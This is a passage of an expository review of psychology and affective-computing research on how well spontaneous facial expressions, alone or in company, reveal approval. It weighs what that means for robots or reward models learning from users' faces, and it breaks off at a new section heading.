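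Heesen and colleagues suggest that people have more voluntary control over the lower face and use it more for communication, while the upper face may show feeling less deliberately. If so, a decoder that used the brow to detect disapproval might transfer better between private and social settings than one that used the smile to detect approval. Fridlund's brow recordings didn't differ reliably between conditions either, although his tape gave people little reason to frown. But a movement that doesn't change with the audience can still be a poor guide to what someone thinks, since people frown in concentration both alone and with others.

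The increase in gestures could make faces harder for cameras to read. Many of the gestures involved covering the mouth or eyes or touching the face, so people may be hiding part of their face when they react most strongly. Heesen and colleagues couldn't tell whether people used these gestures to conceal their expressions or to draw attention to them.

Unlike Lee and Wagner, they found no sign that company affected reactions to amusing material differently from reactions to frightening material. They suggest the results differ because they paired people with someone familiar, while Lee and Wagner used strangers. That would fit the finding by Hess, Banse and Kappas that the relationship matters. The sample is narrow, since 92.5% were white women. People also sat side by side and could see each other's faces out of the corner of their eye, so some of the extra movement in company may be people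 copying each other. Fridlund's experiment ruled this out by putting the friend in another room.

### Expressions of feeling or messages to others

Psychologists disagree about why audience effects happen. Ekman holds that display rules lead people in company to hide or exaggerate the facial movements that their feelings trigger, so expressions should reflect feelings most accurately when nobody else is around. Fridlund sees facial expressions mainly as messages to other people. In his view, friends who share a pleasant experience smile at each other because the situation calls for it, and people who are alone make faces at people they imagine or remember.

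These accounts lead to different predictions about a person alone with a machine. If Ekman is right, she has no reason to pretend, so her reactions should be a good guide to what she feels, though they may be rare if her feelings are mild. If Fridlund is right, her reactions depend largely on whether she treats the machine as someone to communicate with. If she does, she may smile at it out of politeness. Otherwise, her face may stay still even when she has a strong opinion, unless she is thinking of someone she'd like to tell.

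There is good evidence that people's faces carry some information about their feelings even when they are alone. Ekman, Davidson and Friesen (1990), in *The Duchenne smile*, recorded people watching pleasant and unpleasant films alone. Duchenne smiles, which raise the cheeks, were more common during the pleasant films and, unlike other smiles, were related to how much positive emotion people reported. Some researchers now think that raised cheeks indicate how intense a smile is and have no special connection with genuine enjoyment. Even so, the experiment shows that some private smiles can help an observer tell pleasant films from unpleasant ones. Other findings also support the conclusion that solitary expressions are informative. Smiling closely matched funniness in laboratory studies of jokes, and Heesen and colleagues' solitary viewers moved their faces more during the emotional scenes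 than the neutral ones.

Fridlund's own solitary viewers also smiled. He argued that they may still have had other people in mind, because the babies on the tape could have reminded them of people they knew and few people in a psychology laboratory are sure that nobody is watching. This explanation is difficult to refute, since no experimenter can prove that a participant wasn't imagining anyone. Fridlund acknowledged the problem, but pointed out that researchers can still vary how social a situation is and see whether smiling changes with it.

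Another result of the experiment counted against Ekman's account. Fridlund asked five graduate students who studied faces and emotion to predict how happy people would say they were in each condition and how much they would smile. He then treated each student's answers as a participant's data and calculated the correlation between predicted smiling and predicted happiness. It was .94 for people who were alone and −.02 for people with a friend beside them, roughly what we'd expect if company makes people show expressions that don't match their feelings. Among the real participants, smiling and reported happiness were most closely linked in those with a friend beside them. The link wasn't statistically significant in any condition, so the experiment doesn't establish that company makes smiling a better guide to happiness, but it gave no sign that solitude does.

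Fridlund also cites a 1979 study that is more relevant to machines. People watched a monkey playing, a dog playing with a flower, and an ocean scene. They said that all three made them equally happy, but they smiled a lot at the animals and hardly at all at the ocean. Fridlund attributes the difference to animals being social. Alternatively, the animals may have been funnier, since people's smiles match their amusement much more closely than other kinds of pleasure. On either explanation, a robot that quietly does the washing-up well is more like the ocean than the monkey, so people may be pleased with it and show nothing.

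If smiles go with approval, a reward model can learn from them regardless of whether they are expressions or messages. But the dispute matters when a decoder is used in a new setting. A decoder trained on friends watching a robot together could be badly wrong about someone who uses the robot alone, and Fridlund's account gives more reason to expect this than Ekman's does.

### Whether a machine counts as an audience

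Giuliani and colleagues analysed 201 videos of things going wrong between people and robots, taken from five earlier studies with 137 participants (participant count from *Human strategies for correcting ‘human-robot’ errors during a laundry sorting task*, 2025). People moved their heads a lot, made very few gestures and sometimes froze when the problem began. They used fewer nonverbal signals, such as smiles, nods and head shakes, when they were alone with the robot than when an experimenter or someone else was present. Giuliani and colleagues suggest that participants didn't see the robot as a social partner with communication skills like their own.

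This comparison is much weaker than Fridlund's, because nobody randomly assigned people to be alone with the robot or not. In the two studies with a robot bartender, people ordered drinks with an experimenter in sight the whole time. In another study, they built wooden toys with a robot while the experimenter sat behind a wall of posters. People might smile and nod more when ordering a drink than when assembling a toy. The kind of error could matter too, since people talked more when a robot broke a social norm than when it had a technical failure. But if the effect of the experimenter is real, trials with an experimenter in the room will overestimate how often people react to a robot at home. Giuliani and colleagues warn researchers to make sure an experimenter's presence doesn't skew their results.

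Experiments on eye contact are better controlled, though they measure a different kind of reaction. People tend to smile slightly when someone looks at them. In *The eye contact smile*, Hietanen and Peltola (2021) tested whether this depends on knowing that the other person can see them looking back. They seated 33 people in front of a panel that could switch from opaque to transparent. A stranger with a neutral expression sat on the other side and looked either at the participant or away. Participants wore clear glasses for half of the experiment and dark ones for the other half. The experimenter showed them beforehand that the dark lenses hid the wearer's eyes.

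Activity over the smile muscle was greater when the stranger looked at the participant, and also when participants knew that their own eyes were visible. Hietanen and Peltola describe an earlier experiment by Myllyneva and Hietanen (2015) in which some participants believed that a half-silvered mirror prevented the other person from seeing them. These participants could still see the other person, but direct gaze affected their sweating, heart rate and brain activity no more than averted gaze did. So people's beliefs about being seen can change how they respond to the same face.

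Researchers at Tampere University, where Hietanen works, have repeated this kind of experiment with robots. In *Making eye contact with a robot*, Kiilavuori, Sariola and colleagues (2021) compared the physiological effects of eye contact with a person and with a humanoid robot. Samuli Linnunsalo, a researcher in the same group, said in PsyPost's *Robot's eye contact elicits human-like responses in infants* that the responses were similar. In Medical Xpress' *A study predicts smooth interaction between humans and robots* (2020), Hietanen concluded that people instinctively treat a robot as if it could see them, although they know it is lifeless. He contrasted this with video calls, where eye contact doesn't have the same effect on people who know their own camera is off.

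A later experiment, *Psychophysiological responses*, varied whether the robot seemed to act intentionally. The smile muscle responded more when the robot looked at participants than when it looked away, regardless of how intentional it seemed. So people's faces may respond to a robot as an audience even if they don't believe it has a mind. This is consistent with the finding that people react less when they are alone with a robot, because a robot could be a weaker audience than a person.

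These smiles, however, are responses to the robot's gaze and have nothing to do with how well it has done its job, so they don't make feedback more accurate. A robot that looked up at its user after every task would probably get a few extra smiles after its failures as well as its successes, which would raise v and push c towards chance. In Hietanen and Peltola's experiment, participants who reported more social anxiety had a larger smile response to being looked at, so a robot could mistake a nervous user for a satisfied one. Some of these smiles, though, may have been too faint to mislead a robot that relies on video.

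There is less evidence about cameras than about robots with eyes. Hietanen and Peltola describe a study by Gobel and colleagues (2015) in which people watched videos of faces while a camera filmed them. Those who believed that the people in the videos would later see the footage looked less at the eyes of high-ranking people than those who believed nobody would see it. So a camera can change people's behaviour if they think a particular person will watch the recording, but this study measured where people looked, not whether they smiled or frowned.

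Most of the experiments on facial expressions can't isolate the effect of being recorded, because the researchers recorded everyone. Heesen and colleagues used a webcam to record both solitary viewers and pairs. Fridlund suggested that the experimenter and the equipment may have been an audience in all four of his conditions. They may also have been an audience in the laboratory studies of people watching alone, so the results may not describe people whom nobody is recording. These studies are more relevant to a system that learns from faces, because it has to record them too. But a participant who has just agreed to take part in an experiment is probably more aware of the camera than someone who has had one in the kitchen for a year.

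There is even less evidence for chatbots. The robot experiments relied on eyes that could turn towards the participant or away, which a text window doesn't have. Hietanen's remark about video calls suggests that an animated face on a screen might work as an audience only if users believe it can see them, but this is an extrapolation from calls between people. An experiment could test this by giving all participants the same good and bad answers from a chatbot and telling half of them that its camera is on. Facial electrodes could measure both groups' reactions, with a cover story like Fridlund's to keep participants from thinking about their faces.

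## Observations outside the laboratory

Laboratory experiments usually show people things they have no stake in, because it's hard to arrange a major success or failure for a volunteer. Some researchers have instead observed people reacting to events they already cared about, in settings such as bowling alleys, hockey games and the Olympics. Others have used webcams to record people watching advertisements at home. A learning system would have to read faces in conditions more like these. But in most field studies, nobody asks people what they thought of the event, so the researcher has to guess from the outcome.

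### Smiling at the pins and smiling at friends

For *Social and emotional messages of smiling* (1979), Kraut and Johnston watched bowlers roll 1,793 balls. The bowlers often smiled when they were looking at or talking to other people, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare (knocking down all ten pins with one ball or two). In a second study, of 166 balls, bowlers rarely smiled while facing the pins but often smiled when facing their friends. Kraut and Johnston also observed ice hockey fans and pedestrians. The fans smiled both when they were interacting with other people and when something went well for their team. Pedestrians smiled much more when they were talking, but only slightly more in nice weather than in unpleasant weather.

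Other researchers later made the same comparison in different settings. In 1995, Fernández-Dols and Ruiz-Belda studied Olympic gold medallists at the awards ceremony, and in 2003, Ruiz-Belda and colleagues recorded bowlers after strikes and football fans after goals. Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols report the rates from all three projects in *Are smiles a sign of happiness?* (2014). The medallists' figures are the share of time they spent smiling, and the others are the probability of a smile.

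| People observed | While interacting with others | At other times |
|---|---|---|
| Bowlers (1979) | 42% | 4% |
| Ice hockey fans (1979) | 27% | 12% |
| Pedestrians (1979) | 62% | 12% |
| Olympic gold medallists (1995) | Up to 76% | 10% while waiting behind the podium, 3% during the national anthem |
| Bowlers after a strike (2003) | 78% | 9% |
| Football fans after a goal (2003) | 70% | 7% |

The medallists provide the best evidence because some of them later told the researchers how they had felt. They reported similar happiness throughout the ceremony but smiled much more while receiving their medals or greeting the crowd than while waiting. How often a person's approval is visible can therefore change within minutes, even when their opinion of the event stays the same.

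Some of the smiles that the bowlers' friends saw may have been late reactions to the pins, because a smile takes a couple of seconds to appear and a player may have turned round by then. This delay can't explain the medallists' results, since the periods when they weren't interacting lasted about 20 seconds on average. People are expected to keep a straight face during an anthem, which may explain why the medallists smiled only 3% of the time then, but they also smiled only 10% of the time while waiting behind the podium, where that expectation doesn't apply.

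These findings fit Fridlund's experiment, in which people smiled more when they believed a friend was watching the same tape. In *Why Bowlers Smile*, Kraut compares human smiling to the bared-teeth displays that other primates use to signal appeasement and affiliation. He concludes that people are much more likely to smile when interacting with someone than when enjoying something alone.

The user of a robot watches it do a job much as bowlers watch the pins, to see how things turn out, and may then turn to a friend to share the result. A camera on the robot would therefore record the user's face when a smile is least likely. If the camera also covered the friend's side of the room, it would record many smiles that had nothing to do with the robot, as in the hallway study of the coffee-making robot.

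### Winners who don't smile

Matsumoto saw the lack of real-life evidence as a glaring gap in research on emotional expressions, so he and Willingham studied photographs of judo fighters at the 2004 Athens Olympics. They reported in 2006 that 29 of the 40 fighters who had just won a gold- or bronze-medal match showed Duchenne smiles. They argued that the crowd probably hadn't affected these expressions, because these were the fighters' first after the match ended. They also criticised the earlier field studies for using events that weren't emotional enough and for not measuring faces moment by moment.

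Matsumoto and Willingham (2009), in *Spontaneous facial expressions of emotion of congenitally and noncongenitally blind individuals*, then compared these athletes with blind athletes at the Paralympics and found no differences in facial expressions between those who were born blind, those who became blind later and those who could see. Someone born blind can't have learned to smile by watching other people, so this is good evidence that the expressions don't depend on visual learning. But it doesn't show whether an audience matters, because blind athletes know the crowd is there and can hear it.

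To try to settle the question, Crivelli and colleagues recorded 55 winners at a Spanish under-23 championship for seven seconds after each match. They also analysed commercial footage of 119 fighters from 29 countries in the five seconds after an ippon, an instant win that is harder for the fighter to predict than a win on points. Trained coders examined the footage frame by frame and counted a fighter as interacting only if he or she faced the audience and made a communicative gesture, such as a greeting or a sign of triumph.

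Only 24% of the Spanish winners and 35% of the international winners smiled, and 15% and 21%, respectively, showed Duchenne smiles. Of the 33 fighters who showed a Duchenne smile, 31 were interacting with the audience. Most of the fighters who interacted with the audience didn't smile.

The much higher rate in Athens may be due to the use of photographs. Matsumoto and Willingham analysed 190 of the 2,735 that a professional had taken, and a sports photographer probably takes more pictures of expressive faces than of blank ones. Video is better for estimating how often people smile because it includes moments that a photographer would have skipped.

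Crivelli and colleagues concluded that social interaction predicted smiling but happiness didn't. Their evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second. Across the two studies, 35% of gold-medal winners showed Duchenne smiles, compared with 24% of bronze-medal winners and 9% of those who won a preliminary match. The researchers attribute this to the larger and more enthusiastic audiences at medal matches. In the international footage, the odds of a Duchenne smile were about six times as high when winners interacted with the audience. They were 2.6 times as high when winners had won a medal, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Because everyone in the sample had just won, this analysis could only test whether a more important victory produced more smiles, and couldn't compare happy people with unhappy ones.

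The researchers also asked 20 of the Spanish medallists how they had felt. On a scale from 0 to 7, those who had shown a Duchenne smile rated their happiness at 6.3 on average, and the others at 5.3. This difference wasn't statistically significant either, but it corresponds to a correlation of .39, larger than the pooled .30 from the laboratory. With only 20 people, a real correlation of that size would fail to reach significance more often than not. Another difficulty is that the measure of social interaction probably captures some of the happiness as well, because a fighter who throws up her arms at the crowd in delight counts as interacting.

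Even so, most of these people had good reason to be happy and didn't smile. Most unpleasant feelings in the laboratory also went without the expected expression, and Reisenzein and colleagues doubted that weak emotion could explain this. Winning a national title tests that explanation better than a film clip can, because it produces stronger emotion.

Every winning Spanish fighter and all but one of the winning international fighters made some movement that the coders could identify. Most often they opened their mouths (84% and 78%) or lowered their heads (62% and 50%). Crivelli and colleagues suggest that the open mouths came from exhaustion and the lowered heads partly from the habit of straightening the uniform before the referee announces the result. Counting any movement as a reaction would give a visibility rate close to 100% but almost no information about approval. We can't calculate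 sign accuracy from these studies, because the coders looked only at winners and we don't know how often losers make the same movements.

### When the outcome is a poor guide to the opinion

A good result does not always make people happy, although field researchers often assume it does. Olympic silver medallists are a well-known example. In 1995, Medvec, Madey and Gilovich asked observers to rate the emotions of athletes in footage of the 1992 Games, and the observers judged bronze medallists to be happier than silver medallists. The usual explanation is that silver medallists think about having nearly won, while bronze medallists are relieved to have a medal. Neuroscience News' *Facial Expression Software Knows Which Olympic Medal Makes You Happier and Why* describes another explanation, that silver medallists are more disappointed because they expected more. Researchers tested both explanations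 by running expression software on photographs from the medal stands of the 2000 to 2016 Games and comparing the results with *Sports Illustrated*'s predictions.

On either account, a decoder trained to treat second place as better than third would learn to misread reactions, even though its data were accurate. The same could happen with a robot that loaded half the dishwasher when its user expected it to load the whole thing. An engineer who labelled this a success would pair a disappointed face with a positive label. Studies that use the person's own rating or payoff avoid this error.

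Strong feelings can also produce movements that look like their opposite. Winners sometimes cry, for example. Tears of joy are almost impossible to produce in a laboratory, so Krumer and Muse looked for tears in videos of the winners of 446 individual gold medals from 2012 and 2016, according to The Psychologist. People will rarely cry over something a machine does, but a program that treats crying as a sign of distress would misclassify winners who cry with joy.

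### Laughter in everyday life

Sporting victories are rare, so studying them reveals little about how often people smile or laugh on an ordinary day. For *Laughing, Smiling and Talking*, Provine and Fischer (1989) had students log for a week when they laughed, smiled and talked, and who was around. All three were least common just after waking and just before bed, and most common in company. According to Mental Floss, Provine found that people laugh 30 times more often with others than alone. A diary misses smiles that the writer doesn't notice, and people may be less likely to notice a faint smile when they are alone. This could exaggerate how much more they smile in company, but laughs are harder to overlook.

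Provine also listened to what people said just before somebody laughed. Nearly 90% of the laughter followed ordinary remarks, such as "I'll see you guys later," rather than jokes. Laboratory studies of humour wouldn't reveal this, because they give people jokes and then measure their reactions. A system that heard laughter at a dinner table therefore couldn't assume that anyone had found anything funny, let alone approved of what the system had just done. Provine and Fischer concluded that laughing and smiling are brief social acts and have limited value as indicators of a person's ongoing emotional state.

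For *Recognition of Facial Expressions of Emotion is Related to their Frequency* (Calvo, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2014), thirty people each spent three days recording the expressions they saw on other people's faces. They recorded 2,462, or about 27 per observer per day. Happy faces were the most common of the basic expressions, at 31%, followed by surprise. The figures include only expressions that observers noticed and wrote down while near other people, so they describe social life and probably overestimate how expressive people are when alone. They do suggest that a decoder in a busy home would encounter many more smiles than scowls, regardless of what the people there thought of the machine.

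### Viewers at home

From about 2013, researchers began to publish large studies that recorded people's faces at home and also asked for their opinions. *Crowdsourcing Facial Responses to Online Videos*, by McDuff, El Kaliouby and Picard, describes a method in which people watched commercials on a website while their webcams filmed them and software measured their smiles. In under two months, the researchers collected 3,268 videos in which the software could track the face. The position, size, angle, movement and lighting of the faces differed significantly from those in two standard collections of facial recordings, Cohn-Kanade+ and MMI. A program that reads faces well in a laboratory collection may therefore do worse on recordings made at home.

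The recordings covered three commercials. In *Predicting Online Media Effectiveness Based on Smile Responses Gathered Over the Internet*, McDuff, Demirdjian and colleagues used over 1,500 responses to train programs to classify whether viewers liked a commercial and whether they wanted to see it again. The second question is closer to the information a learning system needs, which is whether the viewer would welcome a repeat. They called the problem "very challenging", partly because people differed so much in how they reacted. In a follow-up with all 3,268 responses, *Automatic measurement of ad preferences from facial responses gathered over the Internet*, McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues (2014) claimed to have shown that liking can be measured unobtrusively in realistic conditions.

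With so few commercials, such a program could do fairly well without being able to tell whether an individual viewer liked what she saw. If most viewers liked one commercial and few liked another, it could identify the commercial from the timing of a viewer's smiles and predict the majority's opinion. A fair test of individual prediction therefore compares people who watched the same commercial and disagreed about it.

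In a later, larger study, *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent*, McDuff, Kaliouby and colleagues collected over 12,000 responses to 170 ads. There were 1,223 participants, so each person watched about ten ads and each ad had about 70 viewers. The viewers lived in four European countries, and the ads were for everyday consumer goods, according to iMotions' *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent*. After each ad, viewers said how much they liked it and how likely they were to buy the product.

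Software coded all 3.7 million frames and detected expressions in few of them, which agrees with the laboratory finding that people watching alone often show nothing. But the share of frames with an expression understates how often viewers react visibly. If a viewer smiles for two seconds during a 30-second ad, she has reacted, yet 93% of her frames contain no smile. To estimate the visibility rate v, we'd need the share of viewings that contained any expression.

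Although individual faces were mostly still, the researchers found that the combined responses to an ad rose and fell in informative patterns. They predicted ad liking from faces with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85. Since they were modelling how effective the ads were, this is best read as an 85% chance that the program would score a well-liked ad above a less popular one. It doesn't mean that the program could tell from one person's face whether she liked an ad.

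### One viewer or many

An invented example shows how much these two abilities can differ. Suppose people smile at 40% of the ads they like and 20% of the ads they don't. Ad A pleases 70% of its viewers and ad B pleases 40%, so on average 34% of viewers smile at A and 28% smile at B. A program picks the ad with the larger share of smiling viewers as the more popular one, and guesses if there is a tie.

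| Viewers per ad | How often the program picks the more popular ad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 71 | About 78% |
| 1,000 | More than 99% |

A larger audience helps the program only because its errors about different people tend to cancel out. It doesn't make the program better at reading any one person's face. If someone likes half of the ads she sees, and the program counts every smile as liking the ad and every still face as not liking it, it will be right about her 60% of the time whether it has one viewer or a thousand.

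That makes averaging useful to a developer who wants to know which of two behaviours most users prefer, but much less useful for a robot with one owner. The robot could average over many occasions, but only if it repeats the same behaviour and the owner's opinion and surroundings stay the same.

Averaging also can't remove an error that most viewers share. Suppose ad B is a comedy that still pleases only 40% of its viewers, but 60% of those who like it smile, and so do 40% of those who don't. Then 48% of viewers smile at B, compared with 34% at A, and adding viewers makes the program more likely to pick the wrong ad. This is a real risk because amusement shows on the face more than other pleasant feelings do, and advertisers often try to be funny. Commercials rarely try to annoy people, so studies of them provide much better evidence about smiles and liking than about frowns and disapproval.

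The viewers were an unusual group too. They had agreed to let a website film them, which shy people may be less willing to do, and the first collection included only faces the software could track. They also knew the camera was on, which may have made them more expressive. The recordings are now more than ten years old, and newer software would probably catch some faint smiles that the original programs missed, but it still couldn't detect an opinion that didn't show on the viewer's face.

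Advertisers ultimately care about sales, and people can enjoy an ad without wanting the product. McDuff tested the link between viewers' reactions and sales, using webcam recordings and sales data from Mars, the consumer goods company, and got mixed results. A robot that learned from smiles could have the same problem if its users enjoyed watching it juggle the plates but wanted it to put them away.

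## Tests of how well people and software read reactions

Counting smiles and wrinkled noses could underestimate how much a face reveals, because coders look for particular movements. An ordinary observer can use anything she sees, such as a glance away, a tilt of the head or the speed of a smile. Psychologists have asked people to watch recordings of a sender's face and guess what the sender thought. Their accuracy is also a benchmark for software, which has to work from the same kind of recording.

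### Guessing what someone is looking at

The psychologist Ross Buck developed a widely used version of this test, the slide-viewing method, in the 1970s. A sender sits alone and looks at slides chosen to provoke feelings, while a hidden camera films her face. She rates how pleasant each slide is and describes aloud how it makes her feel. Judges then watch the recording without sound and guess what type of slide she was viewing and how pleasant she found it. Researchers can score the guesses about slide type as right or wrong. They correlate each judge's pleasantness ratings with the sender's across all the slides.

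*Nonverbal communication affect in children* (Buck) describes a version for preschoolers, in which mothers watched their own children through a hidden television camera as the children viewed slides. The 29 children, aged four to six, communicated something about the slides, but some were much easier to read than others.

Winton, Putnam and Krauss (1984), in *Facial and Autonomic Manifestations of the Dimensional Structure of Emotion*, used Buck's method with 20 male students and reported how many of them the judges could read. They hid the camera inside fake laboratory equipment and told the students the experiment was about physiological and vocal responses. The 25 slides showed nude women, landscapes, people at leisure, burned or mutilated bodies, and unusual images such as cubist paintings. Each slide stayed up for 30 seconds. After 10 seconds, a light signaled the student to rate the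 slide from 1 to 7 and then talk about it. Six judges watched each student and rated how pleasant his reaction looked.

The judges' average ratings correlated positively with each student's own ratings for all 20 students, with a median correlation of .50. The correlation was statistically significant for 17 students. With 25 slides, significance requires a correlation of about .34. By the formula used earlier for facial muscles, a correlation of .50 is enough to tell which of two slides a student preferred about 67% of the time.

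These students were talking for most of the 30 seconds and knew that someone was recording their voices, so some of what the judges saw may have been communication with a listener. Winton and colleagues also showed other judges only the first ten seconds, before the students spoke. The median correlation fell to .38 and was significant for only 11 students. Part of this drop could come from having three judges per student instead of six, because averaging more judges cancels out more of their individual errors. If a single judge's ratings correlated at .35 with the student's and at .40 with another judge's, the average of six judges would correlate with the student's ratings at about .50, and the average of three at about .45. On those assumptions, having fewer judges would explain less than half of the drop.

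The results for each type of slide show which feelings the judges missed.

| Slides | Students' own rating (1–7) | Judges' rating of their faces (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Burned or mutilated bodies | 1.43 | 2.96 |
| Unusual images | 4.35 | 3.60 |
| People at leisure | 4.70 | 3.93 |
| Landscapes | 5.84 | 3.93 |
| Nude women | 5.83 | 4.41 |

The students liked the landscapes as much as the nudes, but the judges thought the students' faces looked about neutral while viewing the landscapes. This fits the experiment, cited by Fridlund, in which people smiled at a monkey and a dog but barely smiled at an equally pleasing ocean scene.

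The judges also rated how intense each reaction looked, and they gave the highest ratings to reactions to slides that students found very pleasant or very unpleasant. So the strength of a reaction could show that an event mattered to someone without showing whether she approved of it.

Asking judges to name a specific emotion makes the task harder. In an experiment published in 1986, Wagner, MacDonald and Manstead secretly filmed six students looking at emotional slides and asked 53 others to choose the emotion that each face showed. The judges did better than chance overall, but the only individual emotions they recognized more often than chance were happiness, anger and disgust.

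### Mild preferences in three seconds

Most people will react more mildly to a household robot than to a mutilated body. *Accuracy of Inferring Self- and Other-Preferences from Spontaneous Facial Expressions* (North, Todorov and Osherson, 2012) tested how well judges could infer more ordinary preferences from people's faces. A computer's built-in camera secretly filmed 28 students as they looked at pictures of people, paintings and animals. The students saw each picture for three seconds, then rated how attractive the person was, how much they would like the painting on their wall, or how cute the animal was.

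At least a month later, 26 of the students came back, watched silent three-second clips of themselves and three others, and guessed the original ratings without seeing the pictures. North and colleagues used every clip they had recorded, whereas many other researchers have selected clips that judges tend to get right, which inflates accuracy.

The judges' guesses correlated with other students' ratings at .14 on average. The correlation was highest for animals, at .21. For people's attractiveness it was .06, which could easily have been chance. Of the 26 judges, 22 had a positive average correlation, so most had some ability, though it was weak.

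North and colleagues translate a correlation of .14 into an accuracy of 57% using a standard conversion that adds half the correlation to 50%, not by counting correct guesses. For the same correlation, the formula for picking the preferred picture from a pair gives 54%. At either accuracy, a decoder would be wrong nearly half the time.

The students were not reliably better at reading their own faces. Their guesses about themselves correlated with their earlier ratings at .19, and the difference from .14 could have been chance. The main obstacle was probably that a face seen for three seconds contains little information about a mild preference. If it had been poor knowledge of the sender, the students should have read themselves much better than they read others. However, people rarely watch themselves looking at pictures, so they may not know what their own faces do. A program given many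 of one person's reactions along with her ratings could have information she lacks.

A weak signal also limits how accurate any judge can be. Suppose a judge relies entirely on smiles. If smiling correlates with liking at .30, and her guesses correlate with smiling at .80, her guesses will correlate with liking at about .30 × .80 = .24. Even if she never missed a smile, that correlation couldn't exceed .30 unless she also used something else in the face.

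Experiments like these make judges guess about every clip, including those in which nothing happens. A robot could ignore the blank faces, so its accuracy on the rest might be higher. If a judge is right about blank faces half the time, her overall accuracy is

v × c + (1 − v) × 0.5,

where v is the visibility rate and c is her sign accuracy. An accuracy of 57% could mean that 14% of the clips contain a reaction and the judge reads all of them correctly. It could also mean that every clip contains a reaction and she reads only 57% of them correctly. A robot could learn reliably, if slowly, from the first kind of face, but would get many misleading labels from the second. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to report accuracy separately for clips with and without a visible reaction.

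### Senders matter more than judges

Some people are better than others at reading faces, but Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2008), in *It Takes Two*, found that accuracy depends more on the person being read than on the person reading. They filmed people describing four of the best and four of the worst events in their lives. The speakers then watched their own videos and moved a slider to show how positive or negative they had felt at each moment. Another 33 people each watched 20 videos, with sound, from a set of 40 by 11 speakers, and used the same slider to record how they thought the speaker felt.

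The researchers averaged both sets of ratings over five-second periods and correlated them within each video. The average correlation was .47, but individual results ranged from −.82 to .99. Some of that range must be noise, because a two-minute video has only 24 five-second periods, and a correlation calculated from so few points can be far from its true value.

Judges who said they readily shared other people's emotions were no more accurate overall, with a correlation of only .04. Accuracy depended more on how expressive the speakers considered themselves to be, with a correlation of .21. This kind of empathy helped only when the speaker was expressive. Expressive speakers didn't report stronger feelings than others, so their feelings seem to have been easier to see or hear. Judges could still follow the feelings of the least expressive quarter of speakers to some extent, with an average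 correlation of .34. With only 11 speakers, the size of these differences is uncertain.

These judges could hear the speakers describe what had happened to them, which a camera alone can't record. In a follow-up, *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy*, Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2009) gave 30 new judges only the silent video and another 30 only the sound. The table compares the results with those of the other experiments.

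| What the judges had to go on | What they judged | Correlation with the sender's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video, 30 seconds, six judges averaged (Winton and colleagues) | Strong pictures | .50 |
| Silent video, first 10 seconds, three judges averaged (Winton and colleagues) | Strong pictures | .38 |
| Silent video, 3 seconds, one judge (North and colleagues) | Animals, paintings and people | .21, .14 and .06 |
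| Silent video, one judge (Zaki and colleagues) | Changes in feeling during a personal story | .21 |
| Sound only, one judge (Zaki and colleagues) | The same | .31 |
| Video and sound, one judge (Zaki and colleagues) | The same | .47 |

Unlike the rest, the last three rows measure how well judges followed the changes within each story. A judge who can tell a sad story from a happy one can still get a correlation near zero if she misses those changes. The three rows can be fairly compared with each other because the stories and the task were the same. Judges did better when they heard the speaker than when they saw her, and better still when they had both. Zaki and colleagues think that most of the useful information came from the words, although they couldn't separate the words from the tone of voice.

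This suggests that a microphone could help a robot more than a better camera would, provided that people talk about what the robot does. But once someone says "not there", she is giving an instruction, and the robot no longer has to rely on her nonverbal reactions.

The follow-up also found that speakers who considered themselves expressive showed more intense emotion in their faces and movements when describing bad experiences, with a correlation of .57. For good experiences, the correlation was only .01. Judges who saw silent videos were better at reading expressive speakers than less expressive ones only during the bad stories.

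Zaki and colleagues attribute this to display rules. Nearly everyone smiles when telling a pleasant story, whereas less expressive people hold back their displeasure. They suggest that smiles may therefore reveal less about what a person feels. Their accuracy results don't clearly support this, because judges were about equally accurate for good and bad stories overall. But the difference between speakers suggests caution in interpreting blank faces. When things go wrong, a reserved user may show much less than an expressive one who is just as annoyed, and a robot that treats both alike would underestimate the reserved user's annoyance.

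Asking people to pose would not be a reliable way to find out who is expressive. *Encoding-decoding of nonverbal emotional messages* (Fujita, Harper and Wiens, 1980) used Buck's method to compare spontaneous reactions with posed expressions. How readable a person was in one condition was not strongly related to how readable they were in the other, especially among men. Women were easier to read than men, mainly when they reacted spontaneously. Since the slides seemed to affect both sexes equally, the researchers attributed this difference to display rules. Buck found no evidence of a large sex difference in preschoolers, which fits the idea that people learn part of the difference later.

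### Friends and strangers

If people get better at reading someone's face as they get to know her, a robot might too. Sternglanz and DePaulo (2004), in *Reading nonverbal cues to emotions*, filmed 48 people talking about a very happy, sad or angry experience. The speakers expressed the emotion clearly half the time and concealed it the other half. Another 48 people watched silent recordings of a friend and a stranger and tried to identify the emotion.

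Judges were more accurate with their friends overall, but less close friends were better than closer friends at reading concealed sadness or anger. Sternglanz and DePaulo discuss the possibility that close friends are motivated not to notice feelings the other person wants to keep private. A program has no such motive, so this disadvantage shouldn't apply to it.

*A Longitudinal Study of the Development of Emotional Deception Detection* (Morris, Sternglanz and colleagues, 2016) followed 45 pairs of students who had just become friends. The researchers recorded one friend in each pair watching pleasant and unpleasant film clips, and told her to show how she felt during half of them and the opposite during the other half. The other friend then watched this recording and one of a stranger, and guessed whether each clip had been pleasant or unpleasant.

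Judges were right about friends 62% of the time and about strangers 51% of the time. Strangers' faces may still be readable, because a judge who read every expression perfectly but took them all at face value would be right about all the genuine reactions and wrong about all the fake ones, for a total of 50%. Someone who smiles at a friend's new robot out of politeness is doing much the same as these senders, and a decoder that takes the smile at face value will make the same mistake.

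Judges were better at guessing the type of clip from friends' reactions than from strangers' only when the reactions were genuine. When senders were faking, judges did especially badly, compared with their results for genuine reactions, if a friend covered an unpleasant feeling with a pleasant expression. That kind of politeness would do the most harm to a learning system.

Five months later, the pairs repeated the experiment with new clips. Among the 25 pairs who felt close to each other, accuracy at guessing the type of clip rose from 57% to 72%. To find out whether the judges had become better at reading their friends or the friends had become easier to read, Morris and colleagues also asked the judges to watch the original recordings again. Accuracy on these was only 58%, so most of the gain must have come from the friends becoming easier to read. Pairs who were less close didn't improve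 at all.

The people being watched seem to have done more of the learning than the judges, by gradually adapting their expressions to the friend who was watching them. Judges rated the later expressions as less expressive, so the people weren't exaggerating. The result comes from a small number of pairs, and nobody knows if people would adapt to a robot in the same way. If they did, some of a robot's improvement over time would depend on its user's willingness to communicate with it, and that improvement might disappear with a different user.

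### Smiles of frustration and faces of defeat

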